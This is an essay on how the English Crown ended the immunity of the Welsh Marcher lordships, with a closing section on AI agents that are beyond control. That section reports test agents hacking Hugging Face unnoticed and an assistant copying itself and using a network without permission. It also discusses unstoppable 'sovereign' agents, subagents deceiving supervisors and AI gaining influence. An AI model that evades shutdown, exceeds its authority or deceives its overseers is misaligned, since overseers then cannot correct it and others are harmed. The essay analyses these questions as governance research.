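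Skeel gives no total for Henry VIII's reign, but the preamble to the *Laws in Wales Act 1535* states that the king held many of the lordships and other lords "the smallest nombre". (The act was passed in 1536 but is dated 1535 because the year then began in March.) Henry's largest gain came from Buckingham. If he kept all his father's lordships, the return of Buckingham's eight would have brought the total back to about 52. He also acquired others, including Arwystli and Cyfeiliog in mid-Wales, so the preamble is believable if it refers to the more important lordships.

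### Buckingham's fall

Buckingham was the last very powerful Marcher lord, and he was descended from Edward III. The king had him indicted for treason on 8 May 1521 and executed later that month. One charge was that in 1517 he had sent his chancellor to court to ask for a licence to recruit the king's subjects in Herefordshire, Gloucestershire and Somerset, and to take weapons into Wales. The indictment claimed that he meant to fortify himself there against the king.

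Earlier lords of Brecknock had gone to war with their neighbours without asking anyone's permission. Buckingham had applied for permission, which suggests he did not think his Marcher rights allowed him to raise men in England. Skeel thought the king was jealous of Buckingham's wealth. Even if the charge was false, the government evidently expected people to believe that a lord could still use the March as a base for rebellion.

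The duke's forfeiture gave the Crown most of what later became Brecknockshire, but disorder continued. In October 1528 the burgesses of Brecknock complained that nobody was keeping justice, that the king's tenants were growing poorer and that his income was falling. The king's reply included the forty-shilling bonds. Seven years after taking the lordship, he was still governing it through officers and sureties, much as he had told Buckingham to do.

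### The acts of 1534

Parliament passed several acts about Wales in 1534. Skeel thought that Thomas Cromwell was behind most of them. Bowen prints their texts.

The most important of these allowed royal justices in the nearest English county to have people indicted and tried there by a local jury for murder, robbery, burglary, rape, arson or counterfeiting committed in a Marcher lordship. For the first two years after the crime, the accused could no longer avoid this trial through an acquittal or a fine in the lord's own court.

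The justices still needed to get hold of the accused. If he stayed away, they could outlaw him and send a certificate ordering his arrest to the lord, or to the royal officers if the lordship belonged to the king. The officers of each lordship then had to take him to the next one on the way to England and get a written receipt, until he reached the English judges. A lord or officer who failed to do so could lose £100, which the Crown could raise from his goods or land. In 1445 parliament had relied on a hue and cry to catch Marcher outlaws when they came to market in Herefordshire, but now it expected the lords to deliver them.

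The same act dealt with other abuses in the lordships. If an officer imprisoned someone on a false charge to extort money, the Council could make the officer pay the victim at least 6s. 8d. for each day in prison. Nobody could carry weapons within two miles of a court, or use an old claim of protection called *arthel* to stop its proceedings. Another act allowed the Council to fine or imprison jurors who acquitted felons against good evidence. It required officers to keep jurors without food, drink, fire or light until they reached a verdict. Parliament also banned ferries from carrying people or cattle across the Severn at night, because thieves used them to get stolen animals into Wales.

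The lords kept their courts and could still try felonies. Parliament included a clause protecting their liberties, except where someone had been indicted in England within the two years. But the lords lost the final say, because the king's judges could, for the first time, regularly retry cases that a Marcher court had already decided.

### Rowland Lee

Rowland Lee, a bishop whom Henry made president of the Council in 1534, had to enforce these laws. Skeel thought that Lee's predecessor, John Veysey, had neglected the job. Lee travelled around the border hunting thieves and reported to Cromwell. In one letter he described how his men had brought in a dead outlaw in a sack, tied to a horse. Lee had the body hanged on the gallows as a warning. It was market day, and he noted with satisfaction that about three hundred people had followed to watch.

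The Welsh chronicler Elis Gruffydd credited Lee with more than 5,000 hangings in six years. That figure is hard to believe, and nobody can check it, because nearly all of the Council's early records have disappeared. But it shows Lee's reputation among his contemporaries.

Lee favoured severity and doubted that the Welsh gentry could be trusted to keep order. Early in 1536 parliament allowed the lord chancellor to appoint justices of the peace, local landowners who acted as magistrates, in nine counties. These counties included Pembroke and Glamorgan, where lords had appointed their own judges. Lee objected in a letter to Cromwell that March. He said that few Welshmen north of Brecknock had land worth even £10 a year, and that they had less judgment than land. He feared that thieves would be trying other thieves, which would undo everything he had achieved.

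Lee had some reason to worry. The preamble to the act on juries described how the friends and relatives of accused men got them acquitted, and a magistrate could face the same pressure. But Lee also had an interest in the outcome, since local magistrates would take over some of the work he and his Council did. Cromwell went ahead despite his objection.

### The acts of 1536

Parliament took away two of the lords' royal powers in an act that covered privileged territories throughout the kingdom. From 1 July 1536 only the king could pardon treason, murder or other felonies, and only he could appoint judges and justices of the peace. Writs in these territories had to be issued in his name. The ban on pardons also affected the lords' income, because a lord who sold off his sessions could no longer include a pardon for felonies in the bargain.

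Another act of the same parliament, which Skeel and others call the Act of Union, abolished the March as a separate territory. It joined Wales to England, gave the Welsh the same rights as the king's English subjects, and placed every lordship in a county. It created five new counties, Monmouth, Brecknock, Radnor, Montgomery and Denbigh, and added the remaining lordships to existing counties. Gower went to Glamorgan. Ewyas Lacy, whose tenants had driven out the sheriff of Hereford in 1291, became a hundred of Herefordshire. A group of lordships including Clifford, where the younger Walter de Clifford's family had kept its castle, became another. The act gave these places no more privileges than any other hundred in the county.

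Monmouth came directly under the courts at Westminster. Parliament thought the people of the other four new counties lived too far from London and were too poor to travel there, so it arranged for royal justices to come to them. All courts had to use English, and nobody who spoke only Welsh could hold public office. English law replaced the law of the March, apart from any customs the king and his council decided to keep. The new counties also sent members to parliament.

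The lords kept much of their income. They could still hold manorial courts for small matters and collect customary payments from their tenants. They also kept their rights to wrecks, treasure trove, stray animals and the goods of felons, as though the king had granted these by charter. Sheriffs now took the bonds for appearance and good behaviour, but a lay lord received half the money whenever one of his tenants forfeited a bond. The earl of Worcester, who held Gower and Chepstow, kept his post as justice of Glamorgan.

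Henry was cautious about the new system. The act allowed him to suspend or cancel any part of it within three years. He also needed time to decide where some of the boundaries should run. Parliament gave him three years to do this in the summer of 1536, and another three in 1539 because he had been too busy with other things.

### The act of 1543

In 1543 parliament replaced these temporary arrangements with a permanent system of courts for twelve Welsh counties. It left out Monmouth because that county already came under Westminster. A royal judge held great sessions in each county twice a year, for six days at a time. The judge of Chester took Denbigh, Flint and Montgomery for £100 a year, and three other judges, each paid £50 a year, divided the remaining nine counties. The judges could hear every kind of case the king's judges heard at Westminster, but they could not accept a fine in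 place of punishment for murder or felony.

A freeholder in Glamorgan whose neighbour had thrown him off his land could now pay sixpence for a writ under a royal seal kept at Brecknock. The writ ordered the sheriff, whom the king had chosen, to bring the case before a judge whom the king paid. People in Herefordshire had been able to do much the same since the twelfth century.

The act also gave the Council a basis in statute for the first time. The president and councillors could hear any case that the king assigned to them. Every year they and the judges nominated three candidates for sheriff in each county, and the king picked one. The chancellor appointed up to eight justices of the peace in each county on their advice. This partly addressed Lee's concern about poor and unreliable magistrates, although he had died that January.

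In the lords' courts, a steward could now hear only disputes about sums under forty shillings and minor local matters, and he could not inquire into any felony. Parliament also gave the king seven years to dissolve boroughs the lords had founded and create others in better places. He did not need a lord's consent to abolish a town like Cowbridge, which Richard de Clare had founded without asking the king.

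### What the lords recovered in 1554

In 1554, under Mary I, parliament passed an act to confirm the liberties of the Marcher lords. According to Skeel, it covered their half-share of forfeited bonds and some of the other rights they had kept in 1536. The lords may have wanted a new act because the clauses of 1536 mentioned only lay lords "now being" in possession, which left the position of their heirs and of the bishops unclear. The act protected the lords' income but did not restore their power to try felonies, issue pardons or keep out the sheriff.

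Landowners continued to rely on these rights for decades. Near the end of Elizabeth I's reign, Thomas Cornewall cited the acts of 1536 and 1554 to claim the goods of felons in two former lordships on the Herefordshire border. In 1632 Sir Thomas Middleton, the owner of Chirk, argued that as a Marcher lord he did not have to help pay for repairs to the parish church. The king's Privy Council ordered him to contribute, but allowed him to call the payment a gift.

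## Which means restored royal control

General reference articles on the Welsh Marches often attribute bringing the lords under royal control in large part to grants of English land. On this account, kings gradually tied the lords to the Crown by giving them estates in England, where royal government was stricter and many of them spent most of their time. Marriages between the royal family and the great Marcher families strengthened the tie.

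Skeel, by contrast, thought that nothing could permanently improve in the March until the lords' powers passed to the Crown, as they largely had by Henry VII's reign. The two explanations need not conflict, because "control" can mean either that a lord obeyed the king or that the king's courts and officers could act inside his lordship. A lord who feared for his English manors might stop raiding his neighbour but still keep the sheriff out.

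### What English estates can explain

The best evidence for the common account comes from 1233, when Henry III had sheriffs seize Corfham and the younger Walter de Clifford's other English manors, and Clifford soon agreed to negotiate. But the king had also occupied Clifford castle, so the loss of the manors may not have been why Clifford agreed. *Politics, policy and power* also gives the common account some support, since it describes events in the March between 1254 and 1272 as closely tied to events in England.

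Ties that grew stronger over time are harder to find. The Clares already had large English estates when Edward I came to the throne, yet Michael Altschul, a historian of the family, judged that they governed Glamorgan virtually independently of the Crown. Some of the largest royal grants gave Marcher land to men who were already powerful in England, such as the earls of Lincoln and Surrey under Edward I and the younger Despenser under Edward II. All three men had English property to lose, but the grants also gave them land to govern without the king's sheriffs.

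Edward I may not have intended this. Otway-Ruthven (1958), in *The Constitutional Position of the Great Lordships of South Wales*, pointed out that Edward's charters for the new northern lordships listed no special powers. The Earl of Surrey, for instance, received Bromfield on the same terms as its last Welsh lord, Dafydd ap Gruffydd. She thought royal lawyers of the time would have denied that such general words gave away any important royal right. Yet within fifty years the lords of Denbigh were governing it much as other lords governed Glamorgan or Brecknock.

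Mapping Welsh Marches notes that after 1282 some of the most powerful families in England held the lordships. The immunity lasted another two and a half centuries under them, and Edward IV created a new Marcher lordship as late as 1465. If English wealth was weakening the immunity, it did so very slowly.

### Obedient lords and disorderly lordships

Great English landowners did not always keep order in the March, even when the king wanted them to. Between 1437 and 1442, Henry VI's government tried from time to time to improve security in Wales by working with the Marcher lords, most of whom were great lords in England. According to Griffiths's *After Glyn Dŵr* (2002), these discussions achieved little of lasting significance.

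In 1467 the duke of Norfolk and Edward Neville, Lord Abergavenny, sent commissioners to hold a great court for Bromfield and Yale at Holt castle, because serious crimes there were going unpunished. According to Skeel's summary, the commissioners ordered that only household servants could wear a lord's livery, that vagabonds had to leave, and that nobody could carry weapons in a town or market unless he was attending an officer of the court. Jurors then reported murders, thefts, assaults and abductions.

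Norfolk and Neville were trying to restore order through their own court, not defying the king. The threat of losing an English manor could put pressure on a lord, but most of his tenants had no English manors, so the threat affected them only if it led him to govern them more strictly.

The table separates the two kinds of control for each of the main ways in which the Crown strengthened its position.

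| Means | Lord's personal obedience | The immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Estates in England | Gave the king property that a sheriff could seize | Remained, though some people got round it by suing in English courts |
| Forfeiture | Frightened lords who still had something to lose, and drove some others to rebel | Remained, because kings restored the lordships or granted them out intact |
| Inheritance by the Crown | Made the king himself the lord | Remained at first, but the king could now give it up |
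| Recognizances | Put a lord's money, or his friends' money, at risk | Remained; officers of the lordship took the tenants' bonds |
| Council at Ludlow | Summoned lords and made agreements with them | Weakened, because complainants had another place to go |
| Statute | Threatened lords and officers with fines from 1534 | Weakened in 1534 and ended in 1536 |

### Why the immunity ended

Skeel's explanation fits the end of the immunity better than the common account. By the 1530s the Crown held a third or more of the lordships, including most of the important ones, so when Henry VIII abolished them he was largely giving up his own privileges. But Crown ownership alone did not bring order, as the duchy of Lancaster's lordships and Brecknock had shown. It made abolition easier, though parliament still had to carry it out.

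Skeel also thought that for two centuries after Edward I no king had both the strength and the leisure to attack the lords' privileges. This is less convincing for 1322 to 1330, when many lordships passed through the Crown's hands and kings chose to grant them out again unchanged.

A general drive towards uniformity does not explain why parliament abolished the March but kept Durham and Chester. Geoffrey Elton, a leading historian of Tudor government, saw the abolition as part of a national policy. According to the summary in Thornton's *Lordship and Sovereignty in the Territories of the English Crown* (2021), Elton held that popular support allowed the Tudors to "ride roughshod over the petty kingdoms", and that Thomas Cromwell completed the unification of a country that was already fairly centralised. Thornton objects that other privileged territories did much better than the March. Parliament's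 1536 act on pardons, judges and writs also applied to Durham and Chester, but recent research has found that both remained strong afterwards.

The local-history website Ewyas Lacy offers another explanation, that the lords' wealth and influence had fallen so far by Henry VIII's time that he felt able to act. This overlaps with Skeel's explanation, since much of what the old families lost had gone to the Crown. The lords' decline also helps explain why nobody resisted. Great Marcher lords had led the opposition to the king in 1297 and 1321, but after Buckingham's death in 1521 no lord of his rank was left to do so. The income that the remaining lords kept after 1536 may also have helped reconcile them to the change.

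Davies described a kind of lordship that holding property elsewhere was unlikely to weaken. In his last book, which Thornton takes as a starting point, he argued that a Marcher lord's authority could come closer to a king's than historians usually admit. Such a lord might obey the king in England and at war without accepting that a royal judge could hear his tenants' cases.

### A simple model of deterrence

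A lord who was thinking of defying the king could compare what he hoped to gain with what he might lose. Let B be the gain, E the value of the property at risk, and p the chance that the king seizes the property and keeps it. A lord who cares only about his likely profit defies the king when

B > p × E

In an example with invented numbers, a raid on a neighbour would bring a lord £1,000, and p, the chance that he loses his English property for it, is 0.3. A lord with £10,000 of property in England has an expected loss of £3,000 (0.3 × £10,000), so he doesn't raid. A lord with only £1,000 there has an expected loss of £300, so he does. The example leaves out their Marcher land, which the king could also take, though he might need an army to do it.

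So far the model supports the common account, but allies can change the result. If the richer lord's neighbours promise to fight for him, the king may fail to take his land, or may have to return it in a settlement. Edward II had to order the return of Gower in this way in 1321. If their support lowers p to 0.05, the expected loss is only £500, and the richer lord raids as well.

A king who usually gives land back also lowers p, which is the chance that he seizes the land multiplied by the chance that he then keeps it. In the example, p could be 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If the lords learn that the king keeps only one in ten of the estates he seizes, p falls to 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. The richer lord's expected loss is then £600, and the raid is worth the risk.

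Edward I soon restored Glamorgan and Brecknock in 1292, but he also fined the two earls heavily. Fines can make up for a habit of restoring land. If the king in the example charges £1,000 every time he seizes an estate, the expected loss rises by 0.6 × £1,000, or £600, to £1,200, and the richer lord stays at home again. The lord still has his estates, so the king can threaten him again. A lord who has already lost everything has an E of zero and will take the risk for any gain, which was roughly Roger Mortimer's position in 1326.

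The model also suggests why the threat to English property weakened the immunity so little. Suppose the king orders the richer lord to admit sheriffs to his lordship, and the lord values his independent courts at £5,000. His expected loss from refusing is still £3,000, so he refuses. To make him comply, the king would have to raise p above 0.5.

That would be difficult, because an order of this kind threatens every Marcher lord and gives them all a reason to help each other. A raid mainly threatens the lord next door, who may turn to the king for help, as the earl of Hereford did in 1290. But when Edward's judges demanded an oath the following year, even lords who had no part in the quarrel united against it.

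### What punishment cost the king

A threat works only if the lord believes the king will carry it out. Seizing a lordship could use up the king's money and soldiers. He would also lose the lord's help, and he might turn other lords against him. If all this comes to £2,000 and the raid does the king only £500 of harm, he does better to let it pass. A lord who can work this out will treat p as close to zero. The king may still punish the lord at a loss if he thinks it will discourage several others.

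A Marcher lord's English estates were the king's most useful means of control because they were easy to seize. In 1233 Henry III could take Clifford's English manors by writing to four sheriffs. Taking a castle in the March was much harder, and while the Welsh princes were still fighting, the king might soon need the lord he had driven out.

Skeel thought this was why Edward I had to be careful with the lords early in his reign, when he could not fight the Welsh without them. After the conquest of 1283 he needed them less, and he began to insist that they settle their disputes at law. He made John Giffard and the earl of Hereford go to law some years before he punished Hereford and Gloucester for their private war. In Skeel's view this hurt him later, because resentment left over from the Welsh wars hampered his attempt to conquer Scotland until the end of his reign. She may have overstated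 this, since the opposition of 1297 was widespread.

Later kings were often unwilling to do what that required. In 1389 or 1390 four border counties complained to Richard II that people from Wales were kidnapping Englishmen. They asked for power to write to the steward of the lordship where an offender lived and demand that he punish the man and compensate the victim. Under their proposal, a steward who did nothing would have to answer to the king. This would have put royal pressure on the lords' own officers without sending sheriffs across the border. Richard replied that he would discuss the matter with the Marcher lords and find a suitable remedy.

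Even when the king came in person, his power to deter might last only as long as his visit. In 1456 Sir William Herbert and Sir Walter Devereux seized control of Hereford with the duke of York's Marcher followers. The next spring a court indicted them and their men there in the presence of Henry VI and Queen Margaret. Griffiths quotes a letter that William Worcester, a well-informed observer, wrote from London that May. Worcester had heard that townsmen and local gentlemen would leave with the royal party unless the two sides made peace first, for fear that Herbert's men would take revenge once the king had gone.

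### Durham and the Isle of Man

The bishop of Durham governed a territory in northern England with powers much like a Marcher lord's. Thornton writes that the bishop had a mint from the twelfth century, appointed judges and justices of the peace under his own seal, and had his own sheriff and coroners. But the bishop's powers rested on a royal grant, whereas Thornton, like Davies, thinks the Marcher lords won theirs by conquest. According to *The English Palatinates and Edward I*, Henry III and Edward I tried to impose a new definition of royal sovereignty on the holders of such liberties. This was easier where a king could ask exactly what his predecessors had granted.

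A bishop also had no lawful heir. When he died, the king took custody of his estates and usually had a large say in choosing the next bishop. A king who distrusted a Marcher family had to wait for it to rebel or die out, but he could hope to put a trusted servant into Durham at the next vacancy. Durham still kept its own courts throughout the Middle Ages, and after 1536 it lost only some of its powers. Kings seem to have had less reason to abolish Durham's privileges than Glamorgan's because they had more control over who governed it. Durham also guarded the north against the Scots, which may have made kings more patient with it.

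The Isle of Man is a closer test of the common account because its lords had land in England. Edward III granted the island to William Montagu, to whom he had already given Denbigh. The earl of Northumberland held it after 1399 and lost it for treason, and in 1405–1406 Henry IV gave it to Sir John Stanley. As in the March, the forfeiture changed the lord but not the lord's powers. The Stanleys could tax the island, make laws for it and pardon people its courts had condemned to death. No English court could hear a case from the island, though Thornton found one brief exception under the Tudors, concerning former monastic property.

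The Stanleys became earls of Derby in 1485 and were among the greatest landowners in north-west England. In June 1532 Edward Stanley, the third earl, issued a commission for the Isle of Man in which he called himself its "Soveraigne and liege Lord". He was then at Colham, his manor in Middlesex, less than a day's ride from the king's courts at Westminster. The Crown could easily have seized Colham if he had rebelled. That risk may have helped to keep him loyal, but it did not give English judges jurisdiction over Man.

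Historians have often dated the decline of the Isle of Man's independence to 1504, when the second earl supposedly gave up the title of king. In an earlier essay, Griffiths used this as evidence that Henry VII was tightening royal control. Thornton traced the story to a history that the seventh earl wrote during the English Civil War, which contains many errors. The island's court records still described its judges as the justices "of the lord king" in 1538, where "king" meant the earl. The earl's powers on the island continued largely unchanged long afterwards, whatever his title.

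### The same lords in Ireland

Norman lords also conquered much of Ireland, beginning in Henry II's reign. They too took over from independent native kings, but their greatest lordships, Leinster, Meath and Ulster, remained under the control of the royal government in Dublin. Otway-Ruthven used this comparison to qualify J. G. Edwards's theory that the Marcher lords had inherited their powers from Welsh rulers. She argued that inheritance might explain where the powers came from, but not why the lords of the March kept them when the lords in Ireland did not.

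Her answer was that the conquests happened at different times. The Marcher lords had established their position by the reign of Henry I, before the king's government was strong enough to reach them. When the conquest of Ireland began two generations later, Henry II was already extending royal control in many directions and could extend it to Ireland from the start.

Some families held land in both Ireland and the March. Walter de Lacy, for example, was lord of Meath in Ireland and of Ewyas Lacy in the March, and he was also sheriff of Herefordshire. The king could threaten his English property over either lordship. But Meath was under the authority of the royal government in Dublin, while in Ewyas Lacy a later lord's tenants drove out a royal sheriff in 1291. Since Lacy's wealth in England was the same in both cases, the difference must have come from the history and government of the two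 lordships. Besides timing, having royal officials nearby probably mattered. Ireland had that resident government, but the March had nothing similar until the Council began to meet at Ludlow in the 1470s.

Control from Dublin had its own drawbacks, which Keane (2021) examined in *Managing a medieval frontier* for the period from about 1200 to 1318. The king and his officials in Ireland expected frontier landholders to defend the frontier, largely at their own expense. They tried to encourage this through measures such as making lords build castles, granting out wasteland for settlement, and treating men leniently if they were willing to live or fight there. But they were determined not to give away any royal right permanently, so they granted extra powers rarely and for limited periods. Keane concluded that it was unrealistic to keep power at the centre while leaving frontier landholders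 with the work and cost of defence, and that royal policy often failed to match conditions on the frontier.

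## 2025–2026: AI agents that instructions do not reach

The king could not send a sheriff into Glamorgan, but he knew who its lord was and where to find him. People who want to stop an AI agent may not know who controls it or where to find them. The company whose computers run an ordinary agent can easily shut it down. But instructions may not reach an agent if nobody has the technical means to stop it, nobody can find a court with jurisdiction over it, or it acts faster than anyone monitors it.

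### Agents out of reach

Spore.fun, an online experiment that began in 2024, has agents that hold their own money and can create further agents. No single person can switch them off, and according to *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), even the people who launched them cannot do so. Medieval kings never faced quite this problem, because they could send an army into any Marcher lordship, though it might cost more than they wanted to pay.

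In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine a family whose father has died while his agent carries on trading. The family has the death certificate, the will and a court order, but no address to send the order to. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that, in practice, the person responsible for an agent may be dead, unable to pay, hard to find or outside the court's jurisdiction. This lack of an effective court comes closest to the immunity of the March, although a wronged tenant there could at least go to the lord's own court.

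Speed was the problem in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirmed the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute. At least a week passed between the first sign of trouble and OpenAI discovering that its own models were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that the company had not known what its agents were doing. OpenAI could have stopped them, and courts had power over OpenAI, but nobody gave the order in time. The sheriff of Herefordshire had a slower version of this problem in the 1440s,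 when outlaws came to market for a few days and went home before he could act.

These failures need different remedies. Closer monitoring would help with fast agents, and a new law or treaty might create a court where none exists. Neither would help much with an agent that nobody has the power to stop.

### Hu and Rong on sovereignty

Hu and Rong call an AI agent sovereign when no single party can in practice end its operation. This is much narrower than the usual meaning of sovereignty in political theory, which is the highest authority in a state. Jean Bodin, for example, defined it in 1576 as a supreme and permanent power to make law. An agent that is sovereign in Hu and Rong's sense has no right to rule anybody and does not claim one.

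They separate sovereignty from autonomy, which is an agent's ability to work without constant human direction. An agent's capability is a poor guide to whether anyone can stop it. A very capable agent on a company's own servers may be highly autonomous, but it is not sovereign, because the company can shut it down. A simple program that follows fixed rules may be sovereign if it runs where nobody can interfere with it.

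Sovereignty in this sense also comes in degrees. Truth Terminal, created by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey, ran a social media account and obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters then launched a digital currency that briefly reached a value of $1 billion. But Truth Terminal depended on X, which could have suspended its account at any time. Walter de Clifford's English manors were a similar weak point in 1233.

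Several parties acting together may still be able to intervene where none could alone. The people who run a shared network can change its rules if enough of them agree, though this is difficult. Hu and Fangting cite The DAO, a program on the Ethereum network, which people could halt in 2016 only through a disputed change to the whole network. Hu and Rong add that agents depend on people for money and computing power, which gives those people some influence over them. Designers can also build in limits before they release an agent, which matters more if nobody can correct it afterwards.

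A change to a network's rules could affect every agent that uses it, much as Parliament's act of 1536 changed the rules for all the lordships at once. By contrast, when a king confiscated a single lordship, he usually replaced the lord and left the immunity in place.

However, the lords' immunity was a matter of law. Henry III had acknowledged it in 1268, and parliament could abolish it by passing an act. Hu and Rong call this protection institutional, because it depends on recognition by other people and institutions. They call an agent's protection infrastructural, because it depends on how a network works. If a parliament declared that every agent must obey its courts, an agent that nobody can stop would carry on as before.

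### Why accountability becomes diffuse

When such an agent does harm, the many people who helped keep it running each have a reason to deny responsibility. A cable company carries everybody's traffic without reading it. The people who maintain the shared network process whatever its rules allow, and those who rent out computers may be unable to see what is running on them. The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Hu and Rong compare this with what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which a large organisation causes harm although no one member did enough to deserve the blame. But an organisation has a head who can answer for it, while the companies and volunteers behind a sovereign agent may never have heard of each other.

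Hu and Rong go further and write that accountability "systematically evaporates" from one part of this system to the next. That seems too strong, because stopping an agent and holding somebody responsible for it are separate tasks. A court can punish a man for starting a fire he can no longer put out, and it could likewise punish whoever launched a harmful agent, provided it could identify him and he was alive, solvent and within its jurisdiction. Hu and Rong are more convincing when they say that punishing him might not stop the agent.

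### Who is the lord?

The comparison with the March can work in two ways. In the first, the AI agent is the lord, and the king is whoever is trying to control it, such as a government or the person who launched it. In the second, the lord is the operator, the person or company that deploys the agents and is legally responsible for them. The agents are then the lord's officers, such as his bailiffs and constables, and the state is the king.

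The agents on Spore.fun fit the first version better. They control their own money, and no outside officer can take charge of them. But a Marcher lord owed the king homage and service in war. An agent on Spore.fun has no comparable tie to any government, and its tie to the people who launched it may end once it is running.

OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fit the second version. The company was easy to identify and had property that a court could reach. Its position resembles that of the earl of Hereford in 1291, whom the king's council punished for killings his constable had carried out without his knowledge.

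The king had no officers in Brecknock, but the earl did, and he could find out what his men were doing. In 2026, by contrast, the public authorities had full power over the operator, OpenAI, but OpenAI had lost track of its own agents.

Some proposed cases also put the operator in the lord's place. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who staffs a company with AI agents instead of employees. After the founder's first instructions, the agents act without human oversight, and it may be hard to hold the founder liable for what they do. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, are more worried about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principal and will break the law for him when they expect to get away with it. William Worcester's letter of 1457 described people in Hereford who feared much the same thing from Sir William Herbert's followers.

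O'Keefe et al. also observe that legal immunities often protect governments and their officials from answering for unlawful acts. A government department that used AI henchmen might therefore resemble a Marcher lord more closely than any company does. They propose designing agents that refuse to break certain laws, whoever gives the order. A medieval king could punish a lord's bailiffs or try to win them over, but he could not determine their character in advance.

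In Hu and Fangting's story, while the father was alive, he was the lord and the AI agent was his servant. After he died, the agent was still running his estate, but nobody had authority over the agent.

Agents can also have agents of their own. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers systems in which one AI agent divides up a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The other agents may know things the supervising agent doesn't, and they may deceive it. Glamorgan had similar layers, with lesser lords holding their own courts under its lord. A human operator who talks only to the supervising agent is in the king's position, two steps away from the agents doing the work.

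### Counting agents

The king had only a few dozen Marcher lords to deal with. Arbel and colleagues expect millions of AI agents, which can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear. In an example set in 2030, a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and calls on agents that use other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which of the others made the decision.

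Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an action to the human behind it, while "thick" identification picks out the agent itself, as something that has lasting, consistent goals and that the law could punish or reward. They think the law needs both, because even a careful operator often cannot predict or prevent what an agent does. They compare this with a murder committed by a shop worker, where holding only the employer liable would leave out the person best able to prevent the crime.

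In 1291, Edward I's judges identified both the lord and the individual officers responsible for the raids on Brecknock. The jury connected the raids to the earl of Gloucester, and his bailiffs later owed fines separate from his. Fining the bailiffs worked because each was one man, who would still be the same man when the fine fell due. If an AI agent has a hundred copies, deleting the one that did the harm may leave the other ninety-nine doing the same thing.

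### Death, heirs and property

The king's most regular opportunities in the March came when a lord died, and the Crown could wait for them because it outlasted the lords. With AI agents the positions are reversed, because the agent can outlive its principal. Hu and Fangting write that the kind of agent they describe can go bankrupt but cannot die, since anyone can restart it by paying its costs, even decades later.

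Their paper is written as an imaginary technical standard, dated 2035 and meant to bring inheritance back. Every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. If the owner dies and the heir does not come forward, the community votes on a replacement. If the vote also fails, the agent passes to a common body, or "escheats," in Hu and Fangting's own word.

The paper then describes ways to defeat its own rules. Someone could have a living owner declared dead to take his agents, and an agent could acquire a sham owner whose documents were in order. Each extra check requires another trusted official, and these networks were meant to work without trusted officials. The paper reaches no stable solution. The king's escheators had an easier job, because a dead lord's neighbours could tell an inquiry who he was and what he had held.

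AI agents also differ from Marcher lords in what they own. Every Marcher lord had land, and many had land in England too. Some AI agents hold money, but many own nothing, so their E in the earlier model of deterrence is zero. A threat to seize property cannot affect those agents, though their operators may still have plenty to lose.

It is also uncertain whether an agent would respond to a threat as a lord did. A lord wanted to keep his estates and pass them on to his children. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI agent has no values of its own, only objectives that people have programmed, often badly. Arbel and colleagues think agents already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users. They disagree with LaCroix about where an agent's goals come from, but deterrence depends more on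 whether those goals are stable. An agent with a badly written objective might still avoid a penalty that would get in its way. If its goals changed from one task to the next, a penalty that worked for one task might not work for another.

### Does the economics of agency apply?

Economists have a large body of theory about principals and agents, which several writers have applied to AI. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026), for instance, combines it with the law of agency. Much of the theory concerns what the principal cannot see. LaCroix explains that, in the ideal case, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent serve him, even if their interests differ. An agent who shares the principal's interests can still do the wrong thing if one of them lacks information.

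The economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had earlier disagreed about whether this theory is reassuring about AI. Christiano had described a future in which AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that are simple to measure. Companies would raise their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce the number of complaints without making anybody safer. Some AI systems would also tend to increase their own influence, and people might lose control altogether when many systems failed at once.

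In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that this did not fit what economists knew. Agents can earn extra income, called agency rents, because their principals cannot see everything they know and do. Hanson expected these rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so people with more capable agents would lose more to them but still come out ahead. Even though economic models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, they tend to predict modest losses. He doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do worse by choosing clever advisers.

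Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered with examples of real child rulers in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. One was Edward V of England, the prince who had grown up at Ludlow. His protector, who had been one of the people appointed in 1471 to manage his estates, deposed him in 1483 and became Richard III. Armstrong argued that economists study agents who work under strong institutions that punish them for going too far. In politics those institutions sometimes fail, and he did not think anyone could count on them to restrain powerful AI agents.

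To show how often clever advisers betray their rulers, Armstrong would need to compare the deposed children with children who kept their thrones and with adult kings who lost theirs. But he was right that the economic results depend on enforcement, since most of the models assume that a court will uphold the contract.

Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, and very few have a principal less capable than the agent. Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change their results. The theory was not built to detect a catastrophe of this kind, although Hanson could fairly say that it does not predict one.

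Christiano did not think his scenario required unusually high rents. He worried about what AI systems might later do with the influence they had gained, which models of agency rents do not cover. The history of the March supports this distinction. The fines and fees that lords collected in their courts were a steady, fairly small loss to the king. Roger Mortimer and Henry of Lancaster did far more damage when they deposed Edward II and Richard II, and nobody could have predicted this from the income of their courts.

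### The Mamluks

The Mamluks of medieval Egypt offer a rival comparison, in which the danger came from inside the government. The sultans bought them as boys, often from Turkic peoples, trained them as soldiers for ten years or more, then freed them and gave them the income from land. To stop them from founding powerful families, the sultans took back the land when they died, and their sons could not become Mamluks.

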